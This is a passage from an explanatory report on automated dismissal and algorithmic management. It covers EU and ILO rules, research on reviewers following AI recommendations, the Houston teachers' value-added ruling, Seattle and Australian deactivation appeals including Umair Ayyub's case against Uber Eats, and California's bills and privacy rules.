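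A rule like that could cover layoff lists as well as couriers' accounts. But managers already sign most layoff lists, so the rule would change little for layoffs unless the law also specified what managers had to examine.

The Commission has not committed to what Parliament requested. In the same month, it began consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act, including on algorithmic management. Its policy page, *Future of Work in Europe*, lists "algorithmic management guidance" alongside the Directive. Guidance might help a careful employer, but it would give a dismissed warehouse worker no new right to enforce. It is unclear whether binding rules will follow.

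### The International Labour Organization's convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it a major step towards protecting millions of workers. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it won't help a deactivated driver until their own country has also put it into national law.

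The drafts would have had governments prohibit deactivation on discriminatory, arbitrary or otherwise unjustified grounds, whereas the Directive mostly regulates procedure and leaves the permissible grounds to other laws. The drafts were weaker on automation because they provided for a human review after software had suspended or removed a worker, while the Directive requires a person to make the decision. The negotiators may have changed these clauses before the final vote.

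## Human review and appeals

Most of these rules rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong, either a manager who checks the list before the notices go out or someone who hears the worker's appeal afterwards. Employers accused of automated dismissal usually point to the manager's check, but experiments give good reason to doubt how many errors it catches.

### Following a bad recommendation

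No published experiment appears to have tested managers reviewing a real layoff list, so the closest evidence comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 occupations. Participants who had no AI, or an AI with no racial preference, chose all groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some of those who considered the AI's advice poor or unimportant still followed its bias.

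Nobody's job depended on those choices, but Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) found a similar problem among 181 professional recruiters, who might be expected to take more care. Each recruiter assessed 44 résumés with help from an AI. Recruiters with a better AI were less accurate than those with a worse one, because they put in less effort and followed its advice more readily. An employer that buys more accurate software may therefore make its reviewers less careful.

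*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) has more encouraging results. It scored how equally recruiters' shortlists treated men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own, while the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Candidates whom recruiters found by searching without the AI scored 0.813. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves scored even higher. But they could look beyond the AI's list, whereas a manager who sees only the 100 lowest-ranked employees can't compare them with the rest of the workforce.

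Overriding the software more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service companies that used a job test. Where managers made more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the people they hired did worse on average. But those managers were judging strangers, and someone who has worked with an employee for ten years may have better reasons to disagree with a score.

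Research on judges helps explain why some overrides improve decisions and others don't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the algorithm. In another study, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. When researchers gave a model extra information, it predicted those judges' decisions more accurately but the weaker judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges were probably using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

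### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer mainly needs access to the records behind the score. Human Resources Director's *A layoff selection score needs an explanation someone can review* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer support team ranked by attendance, tickets resolved and managers' ratings. The spreadsheet places one employee near the bottom but does not show that the employee took protected leave and handled unusually complex tickets, or that two managers used different rating standards. A reviewer who sees only the total can only agree with it or guess. The article also warns against correcting such a fault with an unexplained exception for one person, because the fault would remain in everyone else's score.

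Reviewers also need time. One manager would need 50 hours to review 100 names at half an hour each. Employers short of reviewers could start with the most doubtful cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that estimates how far bias affected each hiring decision and puts the worst cases first. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the wronged candidates, compared with 6% for a random check. But the top 1% contained half of them, so the next 4% added little, and finding the rest could take much longer.

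It is harder to give a reviewing manager the authority to change a decision in a layoff than in a dismissal. If the budget requires 100 job cuts, a manager who removes one name from the list normally has to add another. The replacement has a higher score and may be equally good at the job, so the easiest choice is to leave the list unchanged. Managers have more freedom to act on what they find if they can reduce the number of cuts or report a fault without naming a substitute.

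*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that a score can anchor reviewers, pulling their own assessments towards it, and that a display can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. To reduce anchoring, an employer could ask reviewers to write down their assessment before they see the score. It could also require written reasons for keeping a name on the list as well as for removing one, so that agreeing with the system takes no less work than disagreeing.

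### What an override rate can show

How often people overrule a system doesn't show how well they catch its mistakes, although employers sometimes cite this rate in the system's defense. Suppose software flags 100 workers for dismissal, 40 of them wrongly. One reviewer studies the files and clears 20 workers, all of them wrongly flagged. A second clears 20 at random, of whom eight on average were wrongly flagged. Both reviewers overrule the software in 20% of cases, but the first leaves 20 wrongly flagged workers on the list and the second leaves an average of 32.

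A near-zero rate of overturned decisions would be correct if the software made no mistakes, but it is suspicious when the software is known to make many.

A better test mixes in files whose answers are already known. An employer could copy 50 real files, insert an error in each, such as a missing period of leave, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 35, the catch rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The employer would also need to include files without errors, to see how often reviewers overturn correct results, and to remove all the test cases before sending any notices.

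### Whether people think it is fair

Most experiments on how people feel about decisions by software concern hiring, appraisal or loans, not dismissal. Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) gave participants descriptions of management decisions and varied whether a person or an algorithm had made them. Participants thought the two were equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but considered the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating people.

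For *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people and another experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought an algorithm's personnel decision was less fair than an identical human one because they assumed the algorithm had ignored context and qualities that are hard to measure. That assumption is often reasonable for a score based on scans or log-ins.

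Explaining a decision to workers may help them more than adding a human reviewer. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest the result on 267 people who read about automated loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Losing a job is more serious than being refused a loan, so a conversation with a manager might matter more in a dismissal. Explanations can also make a decision feel fair even when it is based on incorrect records.

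### The Houston teachers

The clearest American ruling on dismissal by a score that nobody could check is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, decided in 2017 by the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. From 2011, the Houston school district rated teachers partly on value-added scores, which the software company SAS calculated with its own program, EVAAS. The scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15.

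SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and the district classed anyone with a result of −2 or lower as ineffective. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth an official reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it classed as ineffective, and judged principals on whether the district met that goal. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

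The district maintained that it dismissed nobody solely because of the scores, but the court found evidence to the contrary in the record. The president of the teachers' union identified 12 members and said the district had terminated their contracts for low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings. Four teachers had learned by letter that the school board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them, and the stated grounds included their value-added scores.

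The union and nine teachers sued in 2014. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reports that one of the teachers, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning sixth-grade teacher whom the system had rated ineffective. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts. Because they did not seek damages, they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs.

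Their successful argument relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law. US courts treat a public employee's job as property if a contract or statute protects it, as Texas teachers' contracts did. An earlier ruling by the regional appeals court also required the district to give a teacher facing dismissal enough detail about the reason "to show any error that may exist".

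The teachers could not get that detail. SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The district gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of their pupils, but admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would.

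Judge Stephen Smith was concerned here only with whether SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen but told teachers it could not recalculate one score without paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify one.

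Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They could question the laboratory's director, but the appeals court ruled that this was not enough. Smith thought the teachers' position was worse in one respect, because drug testing is an established procedure, while experts still argued about value-added scores.

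The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to a private company's trade secrets. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but wrote that if a public employer bases dismissals on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He also rejected the argument that a hearing officer could give the score little weight, because the district's own policies used it to define who was ineffective.

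The teachers' other three claims failed:

- They argued that the scores were so biased and unstable that using them was irrational. Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results.
- They argued that the system was too vague to tell them how to avoid dismissal. Smith found that they knew a low score could cost them their jobs, and that a rule is not vague merely because it is unfair or prone to error.
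- They alleged that the district made supervisors adjust classroom ratings to match the scores, in breach of the right to equal protection. The district denied having such a policy. Smith ruled that even if it existed, it did not sort teachers into classes in the way an equal-protection claim requires.

The ruling therefore protects teachers from scores they cannot check, but a district that published its formula and data and let teachers redo the calculation could still dismiss a good teacher whose score was low by chance that year.

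In May 2017, Smith refused the district's request to reject the due-process claim without a trial. The two sides settled that October, so the court never issued a final judgment on whether the district had broken the law. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate teachers' contracts while the scores remained unverifiable. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, it also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

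The district had already stopped using SAS's scores in 2016. The union believed the settlement ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor that could or would meet the court's standard. Education Week (2017) notes that the scores had also put teachers of some pupils, including English learners and high achievers, at a disadvantage, and the settlement did not require anyone to fix this.

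### Private employers and arbitration

An Amazon or Meta employee could not bring the Houston teachers' claim, because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Most private employees in the United States also work "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A union contract that requires just cause for dismissal can offer some protection, since the employer may have to prove its reasons to an outside arbitrator.

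Under individual arbitration agreements, like those the Meta plaintiffs signed, an arbitrator can order an employer to produce documents and may decide more quickly than a court, but the hearing is usually confidential.

Christine Webber, an employment lawyer not involved in the Meta case, says in Human Resources Director's *How hard is it to prove AI-driven layoffs?* that someone who proves that a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees". The applicants suing Workday have been able to sue in open court partly because they had no arbitration agreements with the company.

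Much of the detailed evidence on automated dismissal comes from public disputes, such as the Houston case and the letter from Amazon's lawyer. If disputes over the worst systems mostly go to private arbitration, the public record will make those systems look rarer than they are.

### Seattle and Australia

A few places have given platform workers rights that most American employees lack. In 2021 Seattle became the first place in the United States to let rideshare drivers challenge a deactivation through arbitration. The Drivers Union ran a centre to help them until January 2023, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. Washington State then introduced its own system, in which rideshare companies agree an appeals procedure with a driver resource centre.

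*Deactivation with and without Representation*, an evaluation of the 2021 law, used records of about 1,400 deactivation cases and a survey of 134 drivers. The records give it a considerable advantage over surveys that rely only on drivers' memories. The University of Washington researchers worked with union organisers, who had an interest in the centre looking effective.

Seattle's current ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers other app-based workers, mainly in delivery. Australia's scheme is national and covers both drivers and couriers. According to HR Legal (2025), to qualify, a worker must have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months and earn less than A$183,100 a year. The worker must also have at least two of three disadvantages: weak bargaining power, low pay and little control over the work.

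| | Seattle ordinance | Australian scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Breach of a policy reasonably related to safe and efficient operations | A valid reason related to the worker's conduct or capacity |
| Notice | Normally 14 days, but none for "egregious misconduct" | Normally a warning, then preliminary and final notices |
| Records | Access to the records the company used | Enough information to understand the reason |
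| Human contact | A reply to the worker's challenge, normally within 14 days | A discussion on request, and a human must consider the worker's response |
| Deadline for the worker | 90 days to challenge the decision with the company | 21 days to apply to the Fair Work Commission, the employment tribunal |
| Remedy | A private lawsuit, or an order to redo the procedure | Reactivation and lost pay |

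According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, a worker can sue once the company has answered their challenge to a deactivation, or after 14 days without an answer. Companies may not deactivate workers for the hours they work or for declining offers, and Uber's *Seattle Deactivations Policy* (2024) now lists both as forbidden reasons.

Enforcement is the weakest part of Seattle's ordinance. Until June 2027, the city can check whether a company gave notice and followed the required steps, but not whether it had a permissible reason for deactivating a worker. After that, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, it can also check whether the company investigated fairly, showed that a violation was more likely than not, and imposed a proportionate penalty.

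Australia's procedure comes from the *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024*, which the government amended in June 2026. Under the original version, a platform could suspend a worker before sending the preliminary notice, so the worker might earn nothing while preparing a response. The platform could also treat a customer complaint as established if it would justify deactivation and the worker did not answer it adequately. That is reasonable when the worker ignores a clear accusation, but harsh when the worker cannot tell which trip the customer meant. Platforms did not have to follow the code's procedure in cases of serious misconduct.

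### Umair Ayyub's appeal

The most informative decision on human review so far comes from Australia. Human Resources Director's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes the appeal of Umair Ayyub, a Canberra courier who had made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats. In late 2024, Uber began requiring at least 85% of a courier's ratings to be positive. It did not tell Ayyub about the rule until 21 February 2025, and it deactivated his account that July.

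Customers and restaurants could give only a thumbs up or thumbs down, and just 7.2% of all deliveries received a rating. Of Ayyub's last 100 ratings before the preliminary notice, 20 were negative, nine of them without an explanation. The explanation for one was that he had no delivery bag, but he testified that he always used one, and Uber did not challenge this.

Software ran the whole process up to and including the preliminary notice. A team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's response but could consider only five prescribed matters. Most of what he said fell outside them, including his explanations about parking, traffic and apartment buildings in Canberra.

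Uber had also not disclosed how it measured the 85%. It used a running total that included older ratings and set a separate requirement for the latest ten. Ayyub's ratings after his final warning were 85.7% positive, but the older ones kept his total below 85%.

A requirement of 85% over ten ratings means at least nine out of ten, because eight is 80%. A courier who pleases 88% of customers in the long run would fail it by chance about a third of the time. Over 100 ratings, the same courier would still fall below 85% about one time in seven. A reviewer who could consider only the five listed matters had no obvious way to allow for chance.

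On 10 April 2026, three members of the Fair Work Commission overturned an earlier decision and ruled that the deactivation was unfair. They found that the code calls for a weighing of considerations that "would need to be made by a human actor". They also criticised Uber for judging Ayyub partly on ratings he received before he knew about the rule, and for waiting five weeks to tell him it had decided to deactivate him. The Commission ordered Uber to reactivate him and told the two sides to discuss how much pay he had lost.

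Two earlier decisions had found the 85% rule reasonable. The couriers in those cases represented themselves, while Ayyub had a union and a barrister who could test how the system worked. Whether a worker can find the fault in a rating system seems to depend heavily on who helps them, even if the appeal procedure looks equally open to everyone.

### Results so far

Neither scheme publishes a full set of results. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) reports that 249 workers sought information between January 2025 and early March 2026. Office staff helped more than 30 of them get reactivated and made companies repeat the deactivation process in over 20 instances. These figures don't give a success rate, because some of the 249 may only have had a question, and others may have settled directly with the company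 or sued.

Uber and Instacart had tried to block the ordinance, arguing that it was too vague and that it violated the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. On 4 March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to suspend it. The court reasoned that the ordinance regulates the removal of workers, which is conduct rather than protected speech, and that its standards are clear enough.

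Workers in Australia probably filed just under 400 applications in 2025, because one that was filed on 30 December was numbered 384 (Fair Work Commission, 2026). Some workers apply twice, so the number of people is probably a little lower. In application 384, Uber did not contest that the deactivation was unfair, and the Commission ordered it to pay the driver for lost income.

Uber tried a different defence against Mohammad Hotak, an Adelaide driver. A passenger in a group accused him of threatening them with a baseball bat. He denied having a weapon, said they had attacked him after he asked them to stop using drugs, and reported the incident to the police the same night. Uber deactivated him, then reactivated him six weeks later, just before its response to his claim was due. Uber conceded that it could not show the deactivation was fair but argued there was nothing left to remedy.

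In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission ordered Hotak's reactivation despite Uber's argument and told the parties to work out his lost pay. The lawyers Motro and Setter report that the tribunal was concerned about "tactical reinstatements". If Uber's argument had succeeded, a platform could have deactivated people unfairly, restored only those who sued, and never paid for the weeks they lost.

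Workers lose some of these cases. Human Resources Director's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim* describes a courier whose claim failed because he had not worked regularly for six months. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) summarises the case of a driver with more than 16,000 trips who was deactivated after reports of substance abuse. The decision upheld the deactivation.

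A worker who wins an appeal still has to prove how much income they lost. In a case summarised by Fair Work Mate, Uber argued that a driver who also worked for another platform had lost nothing, but the Commission awarded A$10,609.53. Lost income is hard to calculate without records because platform earnings vary from week to week and drivers have to subtract expenses. *FareShare* (2025) describes software that researchers built with a labour organisation to estimate lost wages for its members' appeals.

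### California's bills and privacy rules

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, known as the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have covered ordinary employees as well as platform workers. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate someone. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a person to review its output alongside other evidence. Workers would have received notice of these systems and access to the data about them that the systems used.

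Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared the concern about harmful uses but thought the notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to innocuous tools. He also considered the restrictions too broad and wanted to see first whether the state's new privacy regulations worked. His objection to the notice requirements has some force, because workers could miss the notices that matter if employers had to announce every scheduling program. It is less persuasive as an argument against requiring a person to review a dismissal.

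State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so neither bill helps a worker who lost a job in 2026.

The privacy regulations that Newsom mentioned will apply to automated decisions about work from 1 January 2027. Larger businesses that use software to replace human judgement in a dismissal will have to tell workers beforehand and, on request, explain how it reached the result. They must also let workers opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

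A business avoids these duties if a human involved in the decision knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to a definition of meaningful human review, and is much more specific than the EU directive's requirement that a human take the decision. Employers now have a reason to arrange such a review, or at least to claim that they have, and a worker who receives no notice may find it hard to tell whether the review took place.

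### What employers say it costs

Employers object that reviews and appeals take time. Formal appeals can take months, and Ayyub won his nine months after his deactivation. The Fair Work Commission's *Change at the Commission* says the tribunal is reviewing how it manages its growing caseload, and early research for the tribunal indicates that many applicants now use AI to write their claims. But a review inside the company can be quick. If Uber permanently deactivates about 1,500 drivers in New York in six months, as Wishnia estimated, one and a half full-time employees could spend an hour on each case. Temporary suspensions would add to that work, though probably not enough to be a burden for a company of Uber's size.

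Companies also worry that fraudsters will learn how to avoid detection. This is a good reason to withhold the exact threshold at which a fraud model flags an account, but not the evidence against a particular worker. A courier who learns that three deliveries on 4 May were logged two kilometres from the customer's address can produce photographs or explain a faulty phone, while a fraudster learns little from the same message except that the company checks locations. Some detection methods will become known over time, and companies will have to change them occasionally.

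The most serious drawback is the risk to customers' safety. *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) reports that a driver with more than 15 safety and conduct complaints got his account back because Uber had not followed the Australian code. The Commission also restored a courier's account in a case involving complaints of sexual misconduct, again because of how Uber Eats had handled the deactivation. Neither outcome means that the complaints were false, and if they were true, the company's mistake puts customers at risk.

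The code allows immediate suspension, so Uber did not have to leave either worker on the road while it investigated. A suspended worker loses earnings during any delay, even when the complaint turns out to be false. If platforms had to pay suspended workers their average earnings, they could still act at once on a serious allegation and would have a reason to finish the investigation quickly.
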